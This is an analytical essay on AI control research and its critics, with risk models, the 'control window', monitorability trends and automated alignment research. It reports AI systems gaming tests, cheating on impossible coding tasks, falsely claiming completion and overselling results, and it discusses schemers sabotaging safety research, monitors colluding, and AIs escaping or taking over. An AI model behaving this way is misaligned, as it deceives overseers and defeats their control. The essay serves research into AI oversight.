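The effect on the reduction is harder to predict, because a weaker opponent would also do less damage without control. Suppose a red team playing a very capable schemer succeeds 90% of the time without control and 45% with it, while a clumsier AI might succeed 20% of the time without control and 2% with it. Control halves the risk from the capable schemer and removes nine tenths of the risk from the clumsy one, but the absolute reduction is 45 percentage points in the first case and 18 in the second. If most real schemers are clumsy, tests against the capable one will understate the share of risk that control removes and overstate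 how many catastrophes it prevents.

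## How much of the total risk control can reach

Red-team tests can show how much control reduces the danger from scheming AIs at one level of ability. The effect on total takeover risk also depends on how much of that risk comes from such AIs. In *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025), the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that they account for a small share of the risk, and that control therefore can't help much even if it works.

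### Wentworth's argument

Wentworth divides the future into two stages. In the first, companies have early transformative AI, which is roughly as able as people. In the second, they have superintelligence, which is far more able. He admits that this is too simple, but it makes his argument easy to set out:

1. Control research deals only with scheming.
2. It deals only with early transformative AI and doesn't aim to work on anything more powerful.
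3. Scheming by early transformative AI is a small part of the total risk. Most of the risk comes from superintelligence, which will probably kill or permanently disempower humanity unless somebody first solves technical problems that nobody yet knows how to solve.
4. The main hope is that early AIs will solve those problems. The likeliest way for this to fail is that they produce flawed work which looks fine, and people accept it.
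5. Control does nothing about flawed work from an AI that isn't scheming.
6. Therefore control research mostly has little effect on the total risk.

Wentworth calls the flawed work "slop". In the story he considers most typical, a company's alignment team asks an early AI how to align superintelligence, and the AI produces a plan that seems good. The team has only worked on weaker models and can't see the plan's flaws. Nobody can test it on a superintelligence without risking everyone's lives. The company builds the superintelligence and discovers the mistake too late, if at all.

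He adds several variants. The company's leaders may want only the appearance of safety, or a large organisation may simplify a good plan until it no longer works. The AI may flatter the researchers by arguing for their favourite ideas. In another variant, somebody examines the AI and concludes that it isn't scheming, but its plan fails anyway. Control can't reduce the risk in that case, because there is no hostile AI to control.

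The third premise allows for some risk from early AIs. In a footnote, Wentworth writes that many researchers put their overall chance of doom at 2% to 20% because they think that is how likely early AIs are to scheme successfully. He finds this range sensible for early AIs, but thinks most of the risk lies elsewhere. Whether 2% to 20% is a small share of the risk depends on the total. If the total is 35%, Greenblatt's estimate, early schemers account for 6% to 57% of it. If the total is 90%, they account for 2% to 22%. Only someone who is very pessimistic about superintelligence can therefore safely accept the premise.

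The first two premises are too strong. In the comments on Wentworth's post, Shlegeris wrote that he counts getting useful research out of scheming AIs as part of control, although Redwood had mostly studied sudden catastrophes because they are technically simpler. He also thinks control probably reduces the risk from "moderately superintelligent" models and would deal with some dangers besides scheming. But he doesn't count getting good research out of an AI that isn't scheming as a control problem, so he and Wentworth agree that control doesn't address slop from AIs that aren't scheming.

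### What Shlegeris defends and what he concedes

Shlegeris called the post a reasonable account of control's main limitations, but found it "very unconvincing" as an argument for giving control less than about 20% of all safety research effort.

That 20% is a share of effort, not an estimate of how much control reduces the risk. Control might deserve 20% of the effort while addressing only 10% of the risk, if researchers can make progress on it more easily than on aligning superintelligence. Shlegeris does describe control as a tractable way to make the situation safer, though not a complete plan.

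His main reason was that preventing early schemers from escaping or massively sabotaging research seems "quite robustly good". He also thought sceptics bore some of the burden of showing that the problem could be ignored. But he had not justified a figure for its importance in detail, which would require forecasting, for example, whether escaped AIs might force developers to build a superintelligence they couldn't control.

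In his interview with 80,000 Hours the same year, Shlegeris conceded that a lot of the takeover risk, and probably most of it, comes from AIs smarter than the ones he had been discussing. If those earlier AIs account for 40% of the risk, for example, and control halves their share, the total falls by less than 20%, because a world that survives the earlier AIs still has to survive the smarter ones.

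About eight months after the first exchange, Wentworth wrote that Shlegeris had not answered the core of his critique, and that he himself had not argued strongly against Shlegeris's position. He thought they had found the crux of their disagreement. Wentworth expects scheming by early transformative AI to be unlikely or easy to fix compared with the other problems, and Shlegeris expects the opposite.

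Wentworth gave several possible reasons. The most important AIs may arrive before there are huge numbers of genius-level ones, or the AIs may fail to cooperate with each other. Reading the AIs' written reasoning may also be enough to catch them. Shlegeris largely agrees about the last point. He told 80,000 Hours that if the AIs automating AI development can think well only by writing out long, readable reasoning, they probably pose no risk. But he expects developers to lose that readability very quickly in a fast takeoff. At least this part of the disagreement should be possible to settle by watching how the models develop.

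### A model with two phases

One commenter on Wentworth's post liked his two-stage picture but wanted numbers in it, so he or she made some up. Humanity has to survive an early phase and then a later one:

P(survival) = (1 − early risk) × (1 − later risk)

With an early risk of 10% and a later risk of 99%, the chance of survival is 0.9%. The commenter supposed that spending an extra billion dollars on control would cut the early risk to 5%, raising the chance of survival to 0.95%. Spending the same money on alignment would cut the later risk to 98% and raise the chance of survival to 1.8%.

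Reducing a risk from 10% to 5% roughly doubles the odds of surviving its phase, from 9:1 to 19:1. Reducing a risk from 99% to 98% also roughly doubles the odds, from 1:99 to 1:49, though the first reduction may look much harder. The commenter assumed that a billion dollars would double the odds in either field, and concluded that the world should spend billions on both.

That conclusion makes sense if there is enough money for both alignment and control. If there is only one billion, spending it on alignment adds 18 times as much to the chance of survival as spending it on control. The commenter presented the model as a reason to disagree with Wentworth, but it supports his view on priorities.

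Now suppose that the later risk is 20%. Total risk starts at 28%, and halving the early risk lowers it to 24%. The gain is four percentage points, which is 80 times the gain when the later risk was 99%, although control has done exactly the same thing. The reason is that

fall in total risk = early risk removed × chance of surviving the later phase

Control reduces early risk by five percentage points in both cases. This lowers total risk by four points if the later risk from superintelligence is 20%, but by only 0.05 points if it is 99%.

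The table compares the two ways of spending the money, with an early risk of 10% throughout.

| Later risk | Total risk at the start | After control halves the early risk | After alignment doubles the odds of surviving the later phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99.1% | 99.05% | 98.2% |
| 80% | 82% | 81% | 70% |
| 50% | 55% | 52.5% | 40% |
| 20% | 28% | 24% | 20% |
| 5% | 14.5% | 9.8% | 12.3% |

Alignment is the better investment in every row except the last, where the later phase is safer than the early one. This assumes that doubling the odds costs the same in both phases, which nobody has shown. At a later risk of 20%, control would be the better use of money if it were much cheaper than alignment, but at 99% it would have to be extraordinarily cheap.

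Wentworth therefore disagrees with the advocates of control mostly about the later risk. He accepts the same range for early scheming as many of the researchers he criticises. Halving the early risk would be only twice as beneficial if that risk were 20% rather than 10%, but 80 times as beneficial if the later risk were 20% rather than 99%.

The same thing happens with Greenblatt's 45% and Kokotajlo's 90% estimates of takeover risk under Plan D. Suppose both think the early phase has a 10% risk and that further control would halve it. Greenblatt's total would fall by about three percentage points and Kokotajlo's by about half a point, a more than fivefold difference even though they agree about what control does.

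### Using controlled AIs for safety research

The model treats the two phases as independent, but what happens in the early phase probably affects the later risk. Most importantly, if control lets companies safely use early AIs for alignment research, that research might make later AIs less dangerous.

When the later risk is very high, this indirect benefit could be far larger than the direct one. If the later risk is 99%, halving the early risk raises the chance of survival from 0.9% to only 0.95%. If the AIs' research also reduced the later risk to 95%, the chance of survival would be 4.75%. So if Wentworth's pessimism about superintelligence is justified, the direct benefit is very small, but the indirect one is very valuable provided that the research is good.

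Some advocates of control would have early AIs build more trustworthy successors rather than align a superintelligence in one step. Shlegeris told 80,000 Hours that Greenblatt had been thinking about how to use controlled AIs to make AIs that people would be 80% less scared of handing control to. He wanted to draw up about 50 projects in advance, so that the AIs could start on them as soon as they were able. Several commenters on Wentworth's post similarly thought that building successors at least as trustworthy as humans was a much easier goal than aligning a superintelligence, and that those successors could take over the rest of the work.

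Wentworth had partly anticipated this. If there are many steps between early AI and superintelligence, each generation has to help align the next. An error that people miss at any step can carry through to the end.

### Why the research may be wrong even if no AI sabotages it

Clymer (2025) writes in *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* that many AI companies mainly plan to automate safety research. He summarises the objection of Wentworth and Eliezer Yudkowsky, another prominent pessimist, as "garbage-in, garbage-out", meaning that people who don't know how to do the research will train an AI to repeat their own bad ideas.

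The UK AI Security Institute has developed a more detailed version. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) ask what could go wrong without scheming. They worry most about tasks that have no clear test of success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. One example is deciding what a result on today's models implies about a more powerful model. An AI trained to win human approval will tend to make the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to catch. It may also make mistakes that no human would make, which reviewers don't know to look for.

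Combining the evidence is another such task. Suppose two safety tests each have a 10% chance of clearing a misaligned AI. If they fail independently, both will clear it 1% of the time. If they share a flaw, both may clear it as often as 10% of the time, and a company that assumes independence would then underestimate the danger tenfold. Bowkis and colleagues expect shared flaws to be more common when copies of one model do most of the research. In other sciences, researchers eventually correct such errors because experiments fail or machines break. In alignment, the company may find out only after it has deployed the misaligned AI.

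There is already some evidence of poor work by AIs. In April 2026, Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* described AIs that oversell their results, play down problems and claim to have finished when they clearly haven't, mostly on tasks that are large or hard to check. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed such tasks 29% of the time. People can still catch many of these errors fairly easily. Arcadia Impact had more trouble catching errors in the case studies in *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, where each run produced a couple of hundred batches of dense, technical output. Researchers who read through the output often came away with biased or incorrect impressions.

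### Where AI researchers have done well

AIs have done much better on safety problems with a clear score. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker one as its teacher. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its teacher, and 1 meant it reached its full potential. Two human researchers spent seven days on the problem and reached 0.23. After five more days and a combined 800 hours, the AIs reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000.

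The AIs' best method scored 0.94 on maths tasks it had not been designed for and 0.47 on coding tasks. But it produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it at full scale on Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic warns that this was an early trial of a single idea. Some of the AIs tried to game the scoring, and Anthropic disqualified those entries.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) reports a later experiment with Claude Opus 4.8 on known faults such as deception and flattery. The AIs' best methods outperformed ideas from 28 human researchers, who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety and had up to eight hours each. The comparison somewhat favours the AIs because it sets their best methods against the humans' single attempts.

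These experiments show that AIs can do useful safety research when a benchmark separates good work from bad. They don't refute Wentworth's argument, which is about work that nobody can score. The trial on Sonnet 4 even resembles a mild case of what he fears, since a method with a nearly perfect score did little on a real model. Anthropic could discover this by running the trial, but a company can't safely test a plan for aligning superintelligence by trying it on a real superintelligence.

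In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith suggests that companies could first automate the research that experiments can check, then use a huge amount of it to improve methods for judging the research that experiments can't check. These include methods for detecting scheming and for helping people assess work they couldn't assess alone. This is more promising than asking an AI for a complete solution, but people would still have to decide whether a judging method that works on checkable problems also works on uncheckable ones. That is one of the judgments Bowkis and colleagues expect people to get wrong.

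### How much of the research benefit belongs to control

Even if AI research does lower the later risk, not all of the reduction is due to control. If the AIs aren't scheming, a company would get much the same research from them without control. Control adds value when the AIs would otherwise sabotage their work, or when the company would not dare to use them without it.

For example, suppose there is a 35% chance that the AIs are scheming, which is Shlegeris's figure for AIs that can replace the best human experts. Suppose also that the later risk is 40% if the safety research is honest and 60% if the AIs sabotage it, and that control prevents half of the sabotage. Control then lowers the later risk by 3.5 percentage points (35% × ½ × 20 points). But if honest research is mostly slop and reduces the later risk only to 58%, the benefit of control falls to about a third of a point, because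 the research it protects does little to reduce the risk.

Sabotage and slop are also likely to occur on the same tasks. Shlegeris told 80,000 Hours that training should correct an AI that does visibly bad work, so a schemer can safely do a bad job only where its graders can't tell good work from bad. Bowkis and colleagues expect honest errors on those tasks too. Better ways of judging difficult work would help with both problems, but Shlegeris said that basically nobody had studied such methods on the assumption that the AIs were trying to defeat them.

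Another objection in the comments on Wentworth's post was that companies would use controlled AIs to build superintelligence faster as well as to make it safer. If both kinds of research sped up equally, alignment would never catch up. Shlegeris answered that the objection counts against almost anything that gives developers more options early on. Another commenter noted that control speeds up work on more powerful AI only to the extent that schemers would have sabotaged that work too.

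It's unclear whether a schemer would rather sabotage safety research or capabilities research. It might target safety research to stay free, but it might also want the alignment problem solved, for fear that a superintelligence would not share its aims. Capabilities research is probably somewhat harder to sabotage because its results are easier to measure. If so, control helps safety research more, though it doesn't create the time to finish it. In their own 2024 case for control, Greenblatt and Shlegeris advise companies to hold off building wildly superintelligent AI for as long as weaker AI can solve the critical problems.

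### Whether control could increase the total risk

In March 2025 Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, extended the worry that foiled attacks cause too little alarm, arguing that control might make matters worse overall. He expects AI incidents to range from trivial to existential. Control would prevent many of the small and moderately large ones. Those incidents might otherwise alarm society into acting while the AIs were still fairly weak. He compared this with aviation, where states acted on known dangers only after people had died. The attempts that got past control would come from more capable and more careful AIs.

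In the two-phase model, even a small effect of this kind could outweigh the benefit of control. Control that halves an early risk of 10% still increases the total risk if it lowers the chance of surviving the later phase by more than about 5% in relative terms, for example by raising a later risk of 50% above 52.6%. Kulveit's argument therefore requires only that warning incidents would help somewhat and that control would prevent enough of them.

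Greenblatt thought the concern was plausible but doubted that control was harmful overall. He asked Kulveit for examples of incidents that control would prevent and that would provoke a strong response to misalignment while posing little existential risk themselves. The best example Greenblatt could think of was a weak AI that escapes, has less than a 1% chance of taking over, and does enough obvious damage to cause more alarm than a foiled escape would. He thought this unlikely because a power-seeking AI would do better to sabotage work quietly, manipulate people, or escape and wait. Without control, people might not notice any of these until it was too late.

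They disagree partly about who receives the warning. Greenblatt meant that the AI company would catch the AI. Kulveit doubted that a company would shut down over something it had found internally, and he cared more about what the public saw. He cited Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot whose strange behaviour unsettled people in 2023, as an early warning that good control would have prevented. Greenblatt replied that Sydney had done little to motivate a response. Another commenter expected society to react only when many people lost their jobs, and thought the outcome would already be settled by then.

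In a further reply, a commenter asked whether Kulveit, if he considers escapes useful warnings, would also favor publishing the weights of AIs able to automate whole fields of research. Anyone could then run them, and the many things that went wrong would provide even more warning. The commenter thought that this would kill too many people and make it nearly impossible to slow AI development afterwards. Kulveit could consistently oppose it too and welcome only incidents with much weaker AIs, but his argument would then apply only to control of those AIs, not of AIs that have a realistic chance of taking over.

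METR found that company agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments in early 2026, but not robust ones. This suggests that there is a period when AIs can escape but can't take over. Kulveit's argument depends on such a period and on AIs causing visible trouble during it, whereas Greenblatt expects capable schemers to wait. A record of incidents by severity would help to show who is right. It would favour Kulveit if it showed many moderate incidents that ordinary control would have stopped, and Greenblatt if it showed quiet sabotage that only monitoring uncovered.

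Comparing how governments respond to public incidents, to attempts that companies catch and disclose, and to laboratory demonstrations would also help. Anthropic ran one such demonstration, an experiment in which AIs resorted to blackmail. A member of its alignment team, quoted on a software developer's blog (Willison, 2026), said it was meant to give policymakers results "visceral enough to land with people". If demonstrations and disclosed attempts lead to regulation about as often as real damage does, society can get warnings without giving up control. If governments act only after real damage, Kulveit's objection is much harder to answer.

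## How long control keeps working as AIs become more capable

The two-phase model uses a single risk estimate for the early phase, but AIs keep improving during that phase, and safeguards that work against one AI may fail against the next. The control window is the range of capability in which control prevents a takeover that would otherwise succeed. It starts when AIs become capable enough to take over without control in place and ends when they can take over despite it.

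The term comes from a critic who thinks safety researchers should shift more of their effort to alignment. The critic measures capability in invented "intelligence points". A misaligned AI would need 200 points to take over if nobody had done any control research, and 225 points against a basic set of control measures, so the window is 25 points wide. These measures might include having a copy of the AI monitor its work, staging fake opportunities to misbehave, and checking the model's internal activity for signs of bad intent.

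The 25 points measure only what control adds to the ordinary safeguards that companies would have without control research, which a 200-point AI can already beat. If the control that companies already use on the default path has raised the capability an AI needs to beat their safeguards to 210 points, careful control can add only another 15.

### Why the window may be narrow and close early

Taking over the world is difficult, and an AI would probably have to do it without being trained specifically for it. The critic therefore expects even the 200-point AI to be very capable and hard for any safeguard to stop. Each further improvement in control has to work against an even more capable AI.

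Alignment researchers work on training methods and data, which do not plan against them. The critic expects their work to get harder too as AIs improve, but more slowly than control will. To the critic, models that learn by imitating examples seem fairly easy to align, and only a great deal of reinforcement learning (training by reward) would completely undo that. This part of the argument depends on how much companies end up using reinforcement learning.

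One reader drew the opposite conclusion and expects that, if alignment doesn't come easily, control will keep working long after alignment has failed. The reader argues that alignment researchers have to contend with the training process itself, which pushes a model towards whatever earns reward. Researchers who look inside a model for signs of scheming usually avoid training against their detection tools, so the tools only have to work against the model, not against the training process. Nobody can yet test either prediction on an AI close to the takeover threshold.

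Monitors might also improve along with the AIs they watch. But a monitor as capable as the AI may collude with it, and a company has to establish that a stronger monitor can be trusted. Restricting an AI's permissions may keep working longer than monitoring, because it doesn't require anyone to judge each action. More capable AIs may also invent better control measures. The critic sees a 55% chance that they will be relatively better at this than at inventing alignment methods, which is too close to 50% to change the conclusion.

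Advocates of control also expect it to stop working eventually. Shlegeris told 80,000 Hours that control probably still helps with moderately superhuman AIs, but that AIs too powerful for any of these techniques might follow soon afterwards. Greenblatt said in early 2025 that control seemed very plausible while AI research is first being automated, if that process is slowed down somewhat, and perhaps even at full speed. He thought clever strategies might keep control working a little beyond human-level ability. But he was "pretty sceptical" that a company could keep meaningful control over vast numbers of superhuman AIs doing work that people can't follow, if all the AIs were misaligned.

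How long control keeps working depends on the number of AIs as well as their ability. Shlegeris pointed out that if a company runs ten times as many AIs with the same staff, the staff can review only a tenth as large a share of the work. He thought this would increase the risk, though by less than a factor of ten. A company could therefore leave the control window by buying more computers, without training a better model.

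### How much effort control deserves

The critic argues from the width and position of the window that safety researchers should put about eight times as much effort into alignment as into control. The critic estimates that about 40 of the 750 technical safety researchers at established organisations work on control and 180 on alignment. Including independent researchers, fellows and student groups, the numbers are about 100 and 300 out of 1,500. By these estimates, alignment already has 3 to 4.5 times as many people as control.

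An extra researcher usually achieves more in a field with fewer people. The critic gives control only a twofold credit for this, because control researchers may run out of good ideas about twice as fast. The critic then estimates that control is around four times less impactful, and arrives at 8:1.

The fourfold disadvantage leads to a best split of 8:1 whether or not it already includes the credit. If it does, control would be an eighth as valuable with equal staffing, and the best split is 8:1, provided that the value of an extra researcher falls in proportion to the number already in the field. If the credit still has to be applied, control is half as valuable at current staffing, so the present ratio of roughly 4:1 should double to 8:1. But all the inputs are guesses, and the critic doesn't consider a ratio half or twice the ideal one a serious mistake.

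Several readers wanted relatively more control research. A separate post, *Alignment researchers should think hard about switching to working on AI Control*, went further, with a guess that its readers should split about evenly between alignment and control.

| View | Alignment to control | Control's share of the two |
|---|---|---|
| Critic's estimate of current staffing | 3:1 to 4.5:1 | 18–25% |
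| Critic's recommendation | 8:1 | 11% |
| One reader | 3:1 to 4:1 | 20–25% |
| Another reader | 2:1 to 3:1 | 25–33% |
| *Alignment researchers should think hard about switching to working on AI Control* | about 1:1 | about 50% |

The reader who preferred 3:1 or 4:1 agreed that alignment should have more people, partly because AI companies are already willing to improve the alignment of their next few models. But the companies' willingness also means that outsiders add less to alignment work. The critic accepted this but said that 8:1 was meant for the whole field, including the companies. If companies had a ratio of 16:1 and outsiders did the same total amount of work, outsiders would need a ratio of about 5:1 to bring the whole field to 8:1.

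The same reader thought the critic had underestimated how long control would keep working. AIs become much more dangerous once they can start rogue deployments, which give them time to make long-term plans and sabotage later models. This reader thought preventing rogue deployments was fairly tractable, since a company can leave its AIs nowhere to think in secret and can block suspicious actions.

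The reader who suggested 2:1 or 3:1 argued that control also helps with AIs that are imperfectly aligned but far too weak to take over. If a model cheats on 10% of tasks that are hard to check, including alignment experiments, monitoring and replacing suspicious actions might reduce this to 2%. The reader also argued that it's easier to tell whether control is working. In response to a similar argument, the critic said that a real schemer might use strategies very unlike the red team's, in a very different setting. The answer was that a company can repeat the tests in the actual setting when the time comes.

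Another reply was that the critic had set the start of the window too high. There may be a fairly long period when AIs can pursue hidden long-term aims but can't take over. If that period begins at 150 points, control could be useful from 150 to 225, three times the range the critic considered. Only the last 25 points belong to the control window, because no takeover would succeed below 200. But an AI at 170 points could still sabotage alignment research or secretly influence the training of its successor, and stopping it could make the 230-point AI safer. This seems to me the best objection, because a narrow control window doesn't limit this benefit.

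The critic also worries that control creates an adversarial relationship, because an AI that learns from its training data that its developers treat it as an enemy may come to behave like one. In terms of Shlegeris's product, control would lower P(doom | scheming) but raise P(scheming). If control halved P(doom | scheming), P(scheming) would have to double, for example from 35% to 70%, to cancel out the benefit. One reader doubted that a useful model would be so easily influenced, and suggested that companies could limit the problem with little effort by telling their AIs honestly how likely they think misalignment is. The critic doesn't think this worry justifies abandoning control.

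Like Shlegeris's 20%, these ratios describe effort, not how much risk control removes. *Alignment researchers should think hard about switching to working on AI Control* gives the usual rule of moving people between the fields until an extra unit of research in either would reduce the chance of doom by the same amount. This rule compares what the last researcher in each field adds, but the total reduction in risk depends on all the researchers.

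Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first 50 control researchers reduce takeover risk by 6 percentage points and the next 50 by only 0.5, while every 50 alignment researchers reduce it by 0.7. With 450 people, the best split is 400 in alignment and 50 in control, a ratio of 8:1. Control then removes 6 points of risk, and alignment removes 5.6 with eight times the staff. With different numbers, the best ratio could equally well be 8:1 even though control removed almost no risk. The ratios also cover only research, and a company can use every known control measure even if few people are developing new ones.

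### How faster progress shortens the window

The critic's window is a range of capability, so how long it lasts for a company depends on how fast AIs improve. If AIs gain 5 points a month, they cross a 25-point window in five months, or in two and a half months if they gain 10 points a month.

In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's own benchmark index, the rate had risen 1.9-fold (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR's overall range was wider, at 1.3 to 3 times the old rate, which would shorten the example's five-month window to between 1.7 and 3.8 months.

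This assumes that the ability to defeat safeguards grows at the same pace as benchmark scores, which nobody has shown. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement. The earlier rate may also have been unusually low. But progress could speed up further as AIs take over more of the research. METR saw no evidence of major bottlenecks over the next 12 months, though it wasn't confident. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, Anthropic removed much of the evidence from the published version, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts by saying the details might help others go faster.

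The acceleration surprised some of the people who made these estimates, including Greenblatt. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. That would shorten the five-month window to about four months, while a speed-up of 1.9 times would shorten it to about two and a half. Greenblatt's 35% takeover estimate predates the METR report, so it may assume that control will stay useful to companies for longer than it will.

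Greenblatt expects much greater acceleration once AIs can do all the work of an AI company. In early 2025, his median guess was that progress would be about twenty times faster for months or years. At that speed, the window in the example would last about a week. But he also thought there was a 25% chance that progress would be barely faster than before, or even slower than that, and the window would then last about five months. His uncertainty about the speed of progress matters far more than a few extra points of control.

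A shorter window doesn't necessarily reduce the safety research done within it. METR attributes most of the acceleration to the use of AI, and a company could use the same AIs for alignment. If they double the speed of both capabilities and alignment research, a window half as long contains the same amount of AI alignment work. Fast progress is particularly bad for the parts of control that depend on people, because human work doesn't speed up in the same way. Fifty reviewers provide 250 months of work in a five-month window but only 125 in one half as long. Company boards and governments would also have half as long to respond if the company caught an AI scheming.

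It is also hard to know when AIs have become too capable for control to work. *Should we control AI instead of aligning it?* argues that control measures plausibly add a margin of safety, but that the size of this margin is hard to know without an accurate estimate of what the AI can do. It warns that a developer who gets this estimate wrong may have gained very little.

If a company's estimates of capability can be 15 points too low, it has to stop at a measured 210 to stay below 225, which leaves 10 of the window's 25 points. If testing takes a month and the AIs keep improving meanwhile, the company loses another 5 points at the old pace, leaving 5, or 10 at the doubled pace, leaving none. A company could also miss the window by training one model with 195 points and the next with 230.

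Several talks at *ControlConf 2026* used a timeline from the AI Futures Project in which AIs fully automate coding by mid-2028, a superintelligent AI researcher follows by early 2029, and superintelligence arrives by mid-2029. This is a 25th-percentile estimate, so the forecasters saw a one-in-four chance of these developments happening at least that early. If control is needed only from automated coding until the superintelligent researcher, it has to hold for somewhat more than six months. If it also has to contain a superintelligence, it has to hold for longer and against an AI that is much harder to control. The conference account says control could clearly reduce risk in both cases, but estimates for the first shouldn't be applied to the second.

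### What changes if nobody can read the AIs' reasoning

Many recent models solve hard problems by first writing out their reasoning in more or less ordinary language. Shlegeris thinks AIs that can only reason this way would probably pose no risk. He told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that if models continued to reason this way, that would be the development most likely to make him much less enthusiastic about control. Companies would then have little need for more elaborate measures.

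An AI might still be able to scheme without writing anything down. Shlegeris thought researchers should measure this ability, and two of his colleagues had helped write about 100 problems in which a model has to plan around some form of oversight. OpenAI's o1 did not look dangerously good at these problems even when it could write out its reasoning, and models did worse when they couldn't. These results were reassuring about the AIs of early 2025, but o1 is now far behind the best models.

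The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines "monitorability" as how well people can tell what an AI is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Readable reasoning is one part of monitorability. In *Loss of Oversight* (May 2026), Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues assessed how people's ability to oversee AIs was likely to change, using 25 expert interviews, a literature review and the institute's own analysis. They expected the foundations of that ability to erode unless somebody intervened.

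The institute then tracked the relevant properties when it tested new models before release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, reports that several of these properties are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), says some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

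Shlegeris expected companies to lose readable reasoning quickly in a fast takeoff. The institute's results suggest that monitoring may already be much weaker by the time one begins, though they don't mean that monitoring has stopped working or that models can now hide all their reasoning. Aryan Bhatt said at *ControlConf 2026* that many current control techniques would become obsolete or need substantial changes if companies could no longer monitor reasoning. The same would apply if AIs began to learn continuously while in use.

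Losing readable reasoning could increase the amount of risk that control removes, even as it raises the overall risk. Suppose the risk from early AIs is 2% if their reasoning stays readable, and further control halves it, removing 1 percentage point. If their reasoning becomes unreadable, the risk is 30%, and control loses one of its best tools, so it removes only a third of the risk, but that is 10 percentage points. These numbers are invented to illustrate Shlegeris's reasoning.

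| Chance that reasoning stays readable | Risk before further control | Risk removed | Risk remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 7.6% | 2.8 points | 4.8% |
| 20% | 24.4% | 8.2 points | 16.2% |

A forecaster who becomes less confident that AIs' reasoning will stay readable, and so moves from the first row to the second, should expect control to reduce the risk by almost three times as many percentage points. But the remaining risk more than triples, and the relative reduction falls slightly, from 37% to 34%. An estimate of control's effect therefore has to include the chance that people can still read the AIs' reasoning.

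Companies could try to keep that chance high. Shlegeris suggested using automated researchers to develop models that still have to reason in readable text. If the researchers made AI 10,000 times more efficient in a year, a company might give up a factor of 100 of that gain to keep the reasoning readable and still end the year with a model 100 times more efficient. He thought a company might accept this if it didn't face fierce competition, but he thought fierce competition was pretty likely.

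## What careful implementation requires and what commercial pressure does to it

Companies may not implement control as carefully as its advocates' estimates assume. *Ten people on the inside* (Shlegeris, 2025) sorts AI developers into regimes by how much effort they put into reducing the risk from misaligned AI. Shlegeris thinks it pretty likely that developers won't meet the highest standard and that at least some will fall far below it.

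### The safety-case standard

The most careful regime is named after the safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. If every developer worked to this standard, the overall risk from AI would be minimal. Shlegeris usually takes the standard to mean that a developer wants less than a 1% chance that its AIs escape in their first year of deployment, and less than a 5% chance if the model tries hard to defeat the safety measures. He thought some developers hoped for even lower risks.

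If an AI escapes only when it tries hard to, the two targets are equally strict when there is a 20% chance that the model tries hard. Shlegeris's estimates of the chance of scheming start at 20% and rise with capability. The table shows how these estimates affect the targets, assuming that every schemer tries hard to escape within the year.

| Capability of the AI | Chance of scheming (Shlegeris) | Escape risk if the company only just meets the 5% target | Conditional risk needed to reach 1% |
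|---|---|---|---|
| Speeds up AI research tenfold | 20% | 1% | 5% |
| Replaces the best human experts | 35% | 1.75% | 2.9% |
| About a million times more effective compute than that | 55% | 2.75% | 1.8% |

From the first row to the last, a company would have to cut the conditional risk by almost two thirds to keep the overall risk at 1%, even as its AIs became much better at beating the safeguards.

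Both targets are about escape, not takeover. An escaped AI might never take over, and AIs might take over from inside the company without escaping. Even so, the targets are far from the 10% or 20% annual takeover risk that Shlegeris expects companies to impose in practice.

It is also hard to show that a company has met the standard. Redwood Research's *Takeaways from sketching a control safety case* describes lessons from working on such a sketch with Shlegeris and UK AISI. Every step required judgment, though the author used to imagine a control evaluation as a box that takes in a red team, safeguards and compute and produces a reliable upper limit on the risk. Somebody has to decide how far the red team may alter the model, whether the test tasks resemble real attacks, and how to turn the red team's success rate into an estimate of risk. Some attacks might take longer than any test can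 simulate. The author expects to be "really uncertain" about control once AIs match the best humans and run much faster, which is when companies would most need a reliable answer.

Greenblatt and Shlegeris forecast that a 5% to 20% risk would remain after a very good test result, which supports the same conclusion. If escape is at least as likely as catastrophe, a company with such a result would probably still miss the 5% target.

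Shlegeris has largely stopped planning for this regime. He told 80,000 Hours that when he and Greenblatt started working on control, about 18 months before the interview, they liked that companies could conceivably base safety cases on it. By 2025 he found it "pretty implausible" that companies would go to such lengths.

### Companies in a hurry

A "rushed reasonable developer" takes misalignment seriously but has little time to be careful. In his June 2026 post for Redwood Research, Shlegeris gives the example of a company that is a year ahead of its competitor and thinks it would be disastrous if the competitor caught up. A "rushed unreasonable developer" is bad at implementing safety measures and unwilling to put much effort into them. In a fourth regime, existential war, a developer considers losing to its enemy as bad as losing to AIs, so it should accept much greater risks.

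The reasonable and the unreasonable developer may end up with equally weak safeguards, but the reasonable one will adopt a cheaper measure as soon as somebody invents it. The unreasonable one may not adopt it unless somebody inside the company has permission to install it.

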